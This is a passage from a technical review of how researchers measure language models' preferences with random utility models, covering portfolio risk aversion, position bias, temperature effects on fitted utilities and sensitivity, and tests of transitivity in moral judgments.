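| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 82% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 54% | 52% | 51% |

At a temperature of 1, Gemma picks the better portfolio 95% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B does little better than chance. Llama would need a temperature of about 0.026 to be as consistent as Gemma. The difference between the two models at the default setting mostly reflects κ, so it is not good evidence that Llama is more undecided about money.

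κ is harder to estimate for the private models because researchers have only sampled answers. Anything about a model's choices that the utility formula misses then looks like extra noise and lowers the estimate of κ/T. This could matter most for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whose choices the formula fitted worst.

Training can change κ as well. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function with a β of 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral. On portfolio pairs not used in training, they recovered a β of 0.000087 and a κ of 1.00. At that κ, when the utility gap is 2, the model has an 88% chance of choosing the better portfolio, up from 52% at the same temperature. A developer can therefore reduce choice noise by training the model, as an operator can by lowering the temperature, and someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which method was used.

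### Consistency across menus

A utility function describes a chooser well only if the choices are consistent with one another. Buchanan and Foster tested for this consistency after removing the effect of the labels by comparing each menu with its mirror image. Suppose a model's logits favour portfolio X over Y by 1 because of their contents, and favour label A over label B by 1.5 whatever the contents. The logit for A then exceeds the logit for B by 2.5 when X is in position A and by 0.5 when X is in position B. Half the difference between these gaps is 1, the part due to the contents, and half their sum is 1.5, the part due to the label.

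On the corrected scores, every model passed the monotonicity test perfectly, always favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But the test requires only that the better portfolio be more probable, so a 51% chance would pass. If Llama 3.1 8B's estimated κ and β hold for such pairs, then at a temperature of 1 it would choose a portfolio with an 8% return and 30% standard deviation over one with a 12% return and 20% standard deviation about 42% of the time. None of Agranov and Ortoleva's students ever changed their choice on the repeated pair in which one option dominated the other.

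A model's choices are transitive if, whenever it favours X over Y and Y over Z, it also favours X over Z. Buchanan and Foster presented the three comparisons in separate prompts. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Haiku broke the rule in about one case in seven, though some of these violations may be sampling error. Its scores come from 25 answers per menu, and if the true chance of choosing an option is 55%, the other option will win a majority in about 30% of samples that size. Portfolios are also an easy case for transitivity because two numbers describe each one completely, whereas moral trade-offs have no agreed common measure.

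The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this principle, adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change the odds between those two. Buchanan and Foster compute the size D of the change in the log-odds and score it as 2/(1 + e^D), so that no change scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's score corresponds to a log-odds change of about 2.7, which would turn an even split into 94 to 6. Llama's corresponds to a change of 0.16, which would turn it into 54 to 46.

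This comparison misleadingly makes Gemma look far less stable than Llama. A model with a small κ has small logit gaps everywhere, so any disturbance to its preferences will also look small in logits. Dividing the change by κ converts it back to units of utility. The results reorder the models, though they are rough because they treat each average score as if it came from one typical menu.

| Model | Independence score | Change in logits | Change in utility |
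|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Among the open-weight models, Gemma 4 has the worst score and the smallest change in utility. Llama 3.1 8B scores well largely because its logits hardly respond to anything.

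Buchanan and Foster's retraining experiment gives some direct evidence that scale affects the score. They trained three otherwise identical copies of Llama with κ at 1, 2 and 4, and the independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. Scale alone would have lowered the last score only to about 0.80, so a larger κ seems to have also made that copy's preferences less stable. Raising the temperature would also improve all these scores, because it shrinks every gap in log-odds.

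### Two identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster presented 170 menus that offered the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B. A random utility model in which only the contents matter predicts an even split between the labels at every temperature. For these menus, they computed a reflexivity score, which equals twice the probability of the less likely label. An even split scores 1, and always giving the same label scores 0.

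| Model | Reflexivity score | Average split between the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 58 to 42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 60 to 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 87 to 13 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 96 to 4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 96 to 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | over 99 to 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | over 99 to 1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | over 99.9 to 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | almost 100 to 0 |

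GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also scored below 0.01. So most of the models are extremely consistent at exact indifference, where random utility predicts the most variation. Sampling at a higher temperature would add little variation. Qwen 3 14B's score corresponds to a gap of about 7.7 logits between the labels, and a 60–40 split would require a temperature of about 19, far above the temperature at which a model's ordinary text becomes incoherent.

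Adding a fixed bonus for one label would not reconcile the random utility model with these results, because the bonus would have to be much larger for identical portfolios than for different ones. On the menus used to estimate risk aversion, the average position effect was 1.4 logits for Qwen 3 14B and 0.4 for Ministral, compared with about 7.7 and 3.1 on the identical menus. Some models favour A on some menus and B on others, so their averages may hide large effects that cancel out, but this is unlikely for Qwen 3 14B, which favoured A across the whole range of returns and risks. Perhaps the network has learned something like a tie-breaking rule and chooses a default label when it finds no difference between the options, but nobody has tested this. Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite pattern, with a smaller position effect on identical portfolios than on different ones.

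Buchanan and Foster's appendix counts how often an open-weight model favours the same label in both orders, which means that position decides the answer. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened on 14% of menus that traded return against risk, and on 42% of menus whose two portfolios differed but had equal utility according to the fitted formula. For Llama 3.1 70B, the last figure was 59%. These results contradict the main text, which says that models show the position effect only when the portfolios are exactly the same, in which case it has no economic consequences.

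If those portfolios were really equal in value to the models, position would decide every choice, and the figure would be higher than 42%. The contents still moved the logits by 1.8 on average, enough for one option to be chosen 86% of the time at a temperature of 1. The utility formula evidently leaves out some of the differences between the portfolios, so only the identical menus guarantee that the contents are tied.

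Other recent work finds that position effects are common but vary widely between models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. The order of the texts decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about law, a Claude Sonnet model had the strongest preference for particular answer slots and GPT-5.6 had almost none.

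The letter A always came first in Buchanan and Foster's menus, so their swaps cannot show whether a model favours the first position or the letter. They report that replacing the letters with randomly chosen tokens made no meaningful difference, which suggests that the model favours the position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* also found that position mattered more than the label on its questions.

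People have habits of this kind too. *Choices from Identical Options*, a set of six studies in *Psychological Science*, found that when a supermarket stocked a product in four rows, shoppers took 71% of their purchases from the middle two. But among routes of equal length, people avoided the middle ones. *Heads or tails?* reports that about 80% of people asked to imagine a series of coin tosses start with heads, and that small changes to the set-up can reverse this. *Position biases in sequential location selection* makes the more general point that people usually favour certain positions among equivalent options, although choosing at random would be sensible.

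So position effects alone do not distinguish models from people. Most of the effects in the table are stronger than the human ones, but the human and model figures measure different things. The 71% and the 80% pool many people, each of whom may have a fixed habit, while each model figure comes from one model's repeated answers. A fair comparison would need people to choose between the same two identical options many times, preferably without remembering their earlier choices.

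### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

Buchanan and Foster could measure these lopsided splits precisely in the open-weight models because they read the probabilities directly. On identical portfolios, Qwen 3 14B gives its less favoured label about once in 2,000 draws. Someone who sampled 20 answers would almost certainly see the same label every time, and could not tell this model from one that gives its less favoured label once in 200 draws. Sampling is also imprecise in the middle of the range. If 70 answers out of 100 are A, the true probability of A could easily be between 61% and 79%.

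Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, work out how much precision a researcher gains by reading the probabilities. They call the sampled answer the "model choice" and the probabilities at the moment of answering the "model belief", though the second name should not suggest a considered opinion. Let b be the probability of option A at the point where the model names its answer in a given run. Then

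Var(choice) = Var(b) + average of b(1 − b)

The left side is the variance of a single sampled answer, counted as 1 for A and 0 otherwise. The last term is the noise from the final draw, and reading b removes it. If the answer is the first token the model produces, as in the portfolio study, b is the same on every run apart from rounding, so all the variance comes from the draw. One reading of b then gives as much information as an unlimited number of sampled answers.

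If the model writes a few words first, b can change from run to run. Sun and Zhang prove that b still has the same average as the sampled choices if the temperature is 1 and the software does not truncate the vocabulary. This is because b is the chance of drawing A given the words already written, and averaging that chance over all possible openings gives the overall chance of A. At other temperatures, the software draws the final token from altered probabilities, so the two averages can differ.

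To measure the gain, they asked GPT-4o to choose Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. They fixed the price of Huggies at 30 cents and varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, with 1,000 runs at each of 16 prices. The model usually wrote a few words before naming a brand. The variance of sampled choices averaged 0.1109 across the prices, compared with 0.0046 for the probabilities, a ratio of about 24. Estimating the effect of price to within 10%, with 95% confidence, took 5 runs per price using probabilities and 93 using choices. Estimating it to within 5% took 16 runs per price using probabilities and 383 using choices.

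Reading probabilities also avoids a distortion caused by greedy decoding. Sun and Zhang give the example of a price cut that raises the probability of Pampers from 49% to 51%. Under greedy decoding, the answer changes from Huggies to Pampers, so the model looks very sensitive to price. If the probability instead rises from 1% to 49%, the answer stays Huggies and the model looks indifferent to price, even though the probability has changed much more.

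Position effects remain even when the probabilities are exact. In the earlier example, where the contents favour X by 1 logit and the label favours A by 1.5, a researcher who looked at only one order would find a 92% chance of choosing X if X was labelled A, or 38% if it was labelled B. The contents alone would produce 73%. Exact probabilities are also not always available. Sun and Zhang obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface in 2025, but Buchanan and Foster report that the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces they used provided none.

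### Other wordings, other menus and longer answers

The estimates of risk aversion all assume the same form of utility function, so they depend on how well that form fits. On the main menus, it accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. But Buchanan and Foster had chosen those menus to contain large, varied differences in return and risk, which help to estimate the slopes. When they drew pairs at random, the same form accounted for only 48% to 71%. The estimates of κ also rose in all seven models, for example from 1.48 to 2.03 in Gemma 4 31B. We would expect this if logits respond strongly to small differences in utility and then level off, in which case no single κ converts utility into logits across the whole range.

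Rewording the question changed some estimates even more. When Buchanan and Foster listed the same numbers in a compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, close to indifference to risk. Under the original wording, the twelve models differ in risk aversion by a factor of about four, so for these two models the choice of wording matters about as much as the choice of model, or more. Gemma 4 31B's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings tested.

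The main results also cover only models that answer without a reasoning trace. As a check, Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing. One might expect this to weaken the position effect, since it gives the model room to compare the numbers.

| Model | κ, immediate answer | κ, after reasoning | Position effect in logits, immediate answer | Position effect in logits, after reasoning |
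|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

κ rose in all four models, so a given gap in utility produced more consistent choices. But the position effect also grew, even relative to κ, and in Qwen it changed direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of the favoured label was worth about 4.5 units of utility when the model answered at once and about 14 after it had reasoned. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning may rationalize a preference for one position or introduce a new one. These are small models prompted to explain themselves, and models trained specifically to reason may behave differently.

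## Measured preferences when the temperature is changed

Changing the temperature can change one measure of a model's preferences but not another, even when both are taken from the same answers. In the portfolio study, for example, the temperature cancelled out of the estimate of risk aversion but not out of the chance of choosing the better portfolio. Researchers who repeated a measurement at several temperatures have mostly compared rankings, which are among the measures least likely to change.

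### Rankings of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. There were too many possible pairs (124,750) to test them all, so they started with a random selection and then added pairs that seemed close in value and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. Each prompt asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each selected pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

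To turn the answers into utilities, they fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the noise follows a normal distribution. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). On every comparison, the fitted model draws one utility for each outcome, and the higher one wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with a mean equal to the difference in means and a variance equal to the sum of the variances. So the chance of choosing x over y is

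P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it wins only 69% of the time, although its mean is as far ahead as before.

As a check on the method, Mazeika and colleagues compared utilities fitted at different temperatures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The mean utilities correlated above 0.99, which is good evidence that the ranking is stable but little evidence of how consistently the models chose. For example, if a model's logits favour A over B by 2 and B over C by 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of choosing A over B from about 88% to 73%, and of choosing B over C from about 73% to 62%, while the ranking stays the same.

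| Comparison | Logit gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| A over C | 3 | over 99% | 95% | 82% |

The ranking is A, B, C at every temperature. Converting the percentages back into log-odds gives gaps of 4, 2 and 6 at T = 0.5, and 1, 0.5 and 1.5 at T = 2. Each gap at T = 2 is exactly a quarter of its value at T = 0.5, so scores built from the two sets have a correlation of 1. But C beats B in 38% of comparisons at T = 2, up from 12% at T = 0.5.

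Comparing Thurstonian means also fails to show how much noisier the choices became. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so if a researcher holds the scale of the means fixed, a rise in temperature has to appear in the variances. In the example, the noise added to each option has a standard deviation of about 1.28 times the temperature, so it grows from 0.64 at T = 0.5 to 2.57 at T = 2. A correlation between means does not measure this change; a researcher would have to compare the variances or the predicted probabilities. The same limitation applies to the other checks in *Utility Engineering*, which correlated fitted means across seven languages, several sets of option labels and prompts with typing errors.

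For one-token answers, the softmax rule keeps the more probable option more probable at every positive temperature. The check could still have failed because of sampling error. Suppose a researcher asks about B and C ten times. At T = 2, C wins a majority in 13% of such sets and ties in another 18%, but at T = 0.5 it wins a majority in only about one set in 2,500. Ranking a single pair correctly therefore takes more samples at a higher temperature. A fit over many outcomes is less sensitive to these errors, because each mean depends on comparisons with many rivals and the errors partly cancel.

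A rank correlation over a long and varied list can also stay high when outcomes of similar value change order. If every outcome in a list of 500 swapped places with its neighbour, the correlation between the old and new lists would still exceed 0.9999. Large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a kayak, mostly determine the correlation, so a high value is weak evidence that two similarly valued outcomes will keep their order.

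### Rankings of models

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, ranked models against one another instead of ranking outcomes within a model. They gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible courses of action. The scenarios were based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map of world cultures, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. A model's score on an axis is the share of its answers at one end. They also tested eleven of the models at a second temperature.

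Didenko and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature, and the rankings agreed closely, with a pooled Kendall's W of 0.962. W equals 1 when rankings are identical, but two unrelated rankings give an average W of 0.5, not 0, so a high W between two rankings can overstate how closely they agree. The ordinary rank correlation between two rankings is 2W − 1. If the pooled figure compares one ranking at each temperature, the correlation is about 0.92, roughly what we would see if four of the eleven models each moved two places.

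The stable ranking of the models is more informative than a stable ranking of outcomes within one model, because the softmax rule doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Model X's logit for the secular answer is 1.5 higher than its logit for the alternative on every item. Model Y's is 5 higher on nine items in ten and 5 lower on the tenth. At T = 1, X gives the secular answer 82% of the time and Y 89%. At T = 0.5, X rises to 95% while Y stays at about 90%, so X overtakes Y although neither network has changed. Either such differences were rare among the eleven models, or the two temperatures were too close together for them to change the ranking.

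The scores are less stable than the rankings. Didenko and colleagues report that scores can shift by more than 20% of the scale, but this range covers changes in role, topic and language as well as temperature, so it does not isolate the effect of temperature.

They also cite Miller's warning about measuring at temperature zero to remove noise. In his example of a true-or-false test, moving from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4 and shifts the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. If the probability of answering "true" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 across questions, these probabilities have a variance of 1/12. That is the only variance left when a researcher reads the probabilities directly or averages many samples per question. Greedy decoding turns each probability into 0 or 1, which raises their variance to 1/4. The answers are then identical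 on every run, but the average over a given number of questions is less precise.

Suppose instead that the number of questions at each probability is proportional to that probability. The average probability is then 2/3. Three quarters of the questions have a probability above a half, so greedy decoding shifts the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) set the temperature to zero and asked eight models which of two films they preferred. GPT-5.4 chose critically acclaimed films over box-office hits in 87.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 77.7% and GPT-5.4 Nano in 70.3%. A model at temperature zero nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so each figure is close to the share of film pairs in which the model prefers the acclaimed film. A slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so sampling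 at T = 1 would probably bring the percentages closer to 50.

Jee and Shaw then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each film a strength π and sets the chance that film i beats film j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). This is the softmax rule for two options, with log π as the score, and under it, upsets happen by chance. At temperature zero, however, upsets come almost entirely from the order in which the films appear, which Jee and Shaw randomized, and from choices that no single ranking can fit. The strengths therefore reflect how consistently a film beats different opponents, not how often a model would repeat a given choice at a higher temperature.

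### Preferences written out at length

In the measurements so far, the model answers with a single letter or option. When it writes a longer answer, the temperature affects every token, and its effect on the preference then has to be measured.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models write probabilities for a traveller's choice among 300 airports in the United States. The prompt gave the traveller's age group, education and departure airport. Here the temperature affects which digits and airport names the software draws, but it doesn't rescale the stated probabilities. Raising it therefore doesn't automatically lower a stated probability of 0.4 for Denver.

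Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments at a temperature of 0.2, with up to 20 separate answers per prompt. They then tried ten temperatures in each of six experimental settings, using a total of 600 calls. The entropy of the distributions, which measures how evenly probability is spread, rose with temperature in all six settings, and the stability of the rankings fell in five. Entropy is zero when one airport has all the probability and about 8.2 bits when 300 airports share it equally.

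Entropy could rise here in two ways. Each answer could spread its probability more evenly, which would mean that the model's stated preferences are weaker at high temperatures. Or the answers could differ more from one another, which would mean that the stated preferences are just as strong but keep changing. For example, if one answer gives Denver 100% and the next gives Chicago 100%, each has zero entropy, but their average has one bit. Comparing the entropy of single answers with that of their average would separate these effects.

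The fall in ranking stability contrasts with the near-perfect correlations for GPT-4o, but the tasks are very different. Most airports in a written list of 300 have zero or near-zero probability, so small changes can easily reorder them. With Indianapolis as the departure airport, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model named 19 destinations in one answer and 32 across 20 answers. The 8-billion-parameter version named 29 in one answer and 100 across 20. The five most probable destinations stabilised much sooner than the rest. Researchers usually want to know the model's favourites, and a stability figure for the whole list may be a poor guide to those.

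Huang and colleagues describe their findings as robust to temperature, meaning that the broad patterns persisted, including large differences between models. Llama models of different sizes produced distributions that were 0.36 to 0.50 apart on a standard measure of distance, while changes to the prompt moved a model's distribution by 0.13 to 0.33. The differences between models also appeared under greedy decoding, so sampling noise does not explain why two models disagree, although temperature does affect how repeatable a model's answers are.

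Longer answers can vary even more. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, and asked for arguments in order of importance. GPT-4o labelled the arguments with values from a list of 301, such as personal autonomy. Values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the resulting rankings in pairs.

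The rankings agreed better after a model had alignment training than before. This training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The rankings agreed poorly for olmo-7b, and they agreed better on everyday dilemmas than on contested public questions. Some of the disagreement may come from GPT-4o's labelling. The experiment used only one temperature, so it doesn't show how much of the variation a lower setting would remove. It does show that rankings of preferences taken from long answers aren't always stable.

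Nair and Wang also found only a weak correlation between the values they inferred from long answers and those inferred from short decisions. A ranking that stays the same across temperatures may therefore still change with the format of the answer.

### Sensitivity to expected utility

Rankings leave out how strongly a model's choices respond to differences in value. The sensitivity parameter in the study by Helzner, written α (alpha), measures this response. If EU_i is the expected utility of option i, on a scale from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best, then

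P(i) = exp(α · EU_i) / Σ_j exp(α · EU_j)

An option that is ahead of its only alternative by 0.02 is chosen 88% of the time when α is 100 and 73% of the time when α is 50. So α has the same role as κ/T in the portfolio study, and in the simplest case doubling the temperature should halve α.

Helzner estimated α for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. In the insurance task, the model chose which of two to four claims to send for investigation. The possible consequences were that neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved it. In *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*, Helzner (2026) gives an example with four claims: a sports injury, a burst pipe, hail damage and a $60,000 theft from a business. The theft involved no forced entry, and the security cameras weren't working. Helzner presented the claims in three different orders, and GPT-4o at temperature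 zero chose the theft in all three.

The other task used gambles on urns, modelled on an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. The gambles paid between $0 and $3, and some descriptions left the urn's contents partly unknown.

In both tasks, the model first wrote a short assessment of each claim or gamble, then saw the assessments and made a choice. Helzner used a program from OpenAI to convert the assessments into lists of numbers, and estimated beliefs, utilities and α together from those numbers and the choices. At each temperature, the model made 300 choices, on 100 problems in three different orders. GPT-4o ran at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.5, and Claude at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

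The table gives the estimated change in α for each one-point rise in temperature. The third column shows the range that contains the true slope with 90% probability under Helzner's model.

| Model and task | Slope of α | 90% range | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
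| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose. Estimates of Claude's sensitivity (α) went up and down without a clear trend. On the insurance task, they were about 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 from the lowest temperature to the highest. Helzner repeated the analysis with three other assumptions about the likely size of α and found the same pattern.

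Even GPT-4o did not follow the rule that doubling the temperature halves α. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, its estimated α on the urns went from 110 to 107, 100, 84 and 52. Under the rule, α should have fallen by 57% between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, but it fell by only 7%. Between 0.7 and 1.5 it should have fallen by 53%, and it fell by 48%. At temperature zero, α should have been infinite, but the estimate was 110.

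A likely reason is that α, like the estimates of κ/T for the private models, also absorbs whatever the fitted utilities fail to explain. At temperature zero the model may choose the same gamble every time, but if the fitted utilities favour another one, the estimate of α comes down. Suppose this misfit and the sampling noise are independent. Their squares then add, roughly as follows:

1/α² = a² + b²T²

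Here a is the misfit and b is the noise that each unit of temperature adds. If we choose a and b to match GPT-4o's urn estimates at temperatures of 0 and 1.5, the formula predicts an α of 103 at 0.3, 83 at 0.7 and 69 at 1. Helzner's estimates at these temperatures are somewhat higher, but their 90% ranges include all three predictions. The formula is a rough guide, since the two sources of noise may not combine exactly this way. But it shows why changing a low temperature may have little effect on α. When T is small, misfit accounts for most of 1/α².

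### Whether Claude really differs from GPT-4o

Helzner first ran GPT-4o on the insurance task and Claude on the urns. When Claude showed no clear decline, he ran the two missing combinations to see whether the model or the task was responsible. The pattern seems to depend on the model, since GPT-4o's sensitivity declined on both tasks and Claude's showed no clear decline on either. In *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026), an online analysis from May, he concluded that the effect of temperature on sensitivity is specific to the model. In his July paper, he calls the Claude results inconclusive, which fits the evidence better.

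One reason is that GPT-4o was tested at temperatures up to 1.5 and Claude only up to 1. GPT-4o's steepest decline on the urns came between 1 and 1.5. The May analysis repeated the calculation for GPT-4o without the highest temperature. The probability of a negative slope fell from 0.99 to 0.94 on the insurance task and from 0.98 to 0.77 on the urns, where it matched Claude's. The probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper than Claude's on the urns was then only 0.61.

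Helzner took these results to confirm that the contrast does not depend on the wider range. That is reasonable for the insurance task, where the probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper stayed at about 0.82, but not convincing for the urns, where most of the apparent difference disappeared.

The insurance study of Claude was also too imprecise to detect a moderate effect. Helzner calculates that α would have had to fall by about 36, roughly half its average level, as temperature rose from 0 to 1 for the analysis to detect a decline reliably. GPT-4o's estimated decline on the same task was only about 25. If Claude's true decline had been the same size, the analysis would typically have given a probability of about 0.87 that the slope was negative, below the threshold of 0.95. The data are therefore consistent with either a real decline in Claude or none.

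A poor fit to expected utility could also hide the effect of temperature. On the urns, Claude's α at temperature zero was 85, compared with 110 for GPT-4o, which suggests that expected utility explained Claude's choices less well. If temperature added the same amount of noise to both models' choices, the rough formula above predicts that Claude's α would drop to about 62 at a temperature of 1. Helzner's estimate was 66, with a range of 45 to 100, so the data are consistent with temperature affecting both models in the same way.

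Some of the misfit may come from the method. Helzner used OpenAI's program to convert both models' assessments into numbers, and that program may miss distinctions that affected Claude's choices. He proposes repeating the analysis with another program of this kind.

Temperature may still affect Claude less. The same temperature adds different amounts of noise to models whose logit gaps differ in size, as the estimates of κ showed for portfolios. Helzner also suggests that a model's later training may keep its selected option constant while the wording around it varies. Both ideas could be tested by asking the same question many times, with the options in the same order, and counting how often the choice changes. If Claude's choices hardly change at a temperature of 1, sampling noise is small. If they change often while α stays level, α does not capture the noise. Helzner's three presentations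 of each problem can't be used for this test because the order of the options changed between them.

The design also does not show whether GPT-4o's decline at high temperature comes from writing worse assessments, choosing less reliably among good ones, or both. An experimenter could separate the two effects by changing the temperature only for the final choice, with the assessments held fixed, and then only for the assessments.

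### When researchers cannot set the temperature

All these tests depend on access to the temperature setting, and commercial providers decide what range they allow. Helzner's temperatures differed because Anthropic's interface accepted values from 0 to 1 and OpenAI's from 0 to 2. Jee and Shaw report setting the temperature to zero on all eight of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the setting was available for at least some recent commercial models. But a result at one temperature cannot show how a preference changes with temperature.

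If a provider fixes the temperature, researchers can still rank outcomes by sampling many answers. For a one-token choice, they can also calculate how often the model would choose each option at other temperatures. Suppose a model chooses A over B 73% of the time at a fixed temperature of 1. The log-odds of A are then about 1, and halving the temperature would double them to 2, so the model would choose A 88% of the time. This calculation requires the provider to disclose the temperature, and it fails if top-p truncation has removed one of the options. It is also imprecise for strong preferences, because researchers can't tell how large the logit gap is if every sampled answer is A.

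Such a calculation does not work for a model that writes a reasoning trace before answering, because a different temperature would also have changed the reasoning. If the temperature is fixed, a researcher can measure how much the model's answers vary, but not how much less they would vary at a lower temperature. Open-weight models avoid this problem because whoever runs them can set the temperature.

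## Moral trade-offs: one ranking with errors or a mix of rankings

Fitting utilities to a language model's choices produces a ranking of the options even if the choices don't follow one. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether any ranking fits the choices. They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse and checked the answers for transitivity, as in the portfolio study.

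Variable answers make this harder to check. Someone who judges X worse than Y 70% of the time may have a single ranking and sometimes make mistakes. Or they may have several coherent rankings and use different ones at different times, which is the shifting-tastes explanation of human variability. Wasson and colleagues tested both possibilities with three models of choice that Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues had applied to people in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025).

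### Three models of variable choice

Three of the violations that Wasson and colleagues used are a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike, and an American ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans. Below, one violation "beats" another when the chooser judges it worse.

The weak utility model assumes one ranking with errors, and requires at least half of the choices on every pair to follow that ranking. Suppose the traps beat the grade 70% of the time, the grade beats the joke 70% of the time, and the traps beat the joke 60% of the time. These choices fit the ranking traps, grade, joke. If the traps beat the joke only 40% of the time, the majority choices would form a cycle and no ranking would fit.

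The high certainty model also assumes one ranking, but it requires at least 90% of the choices on every pair to follow that ranking. The percentages above are too low to fit this model. A chooser with 95%, 95% and 98% would fit it.

The general random utility model assumes that the chooser draws from a mix of coherent rankings. As we saw earlier, the three frequencies around a cycle then can't add up to more than 2. Here, that means the joke can't beat the traps more often than the grade beats the traps and the joke beats the grade combined. Suppose the traps beat the grade 90% of the time and the grade beats the joke 90% of the time. Each of those results is reversed 10% of the time, so the joke can beat the traps at most 20% of the time. If it beats them 40% of the time, the chooser is not drawing from any mix of coherent rankings.

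| Traps beat grade | Grade beats joke | Traps beat joke | Weak utility | High certainty | Mix of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 98% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | Fits | Fits | Fails |

The last row may be surprising, since this chooser almost always follows one ranking. The explanation is that it picks the joke over the traps 5% of the time, while the other reversals add up to only 2%.

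*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) recommends against using the weak utility model to test whether a person's preferences are transitive. Someone who moves between coherent rankings can fail the test, as in the third row. The test also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

### Five language models and seven kinds of violation

Wasson and colleagues based their violations on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. They used seven: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each violation was a one-sentence scenario that about 30 people had already rated for wrongness. The scenarios came in six blocks of decreasing severity, each with one scenario per concern.

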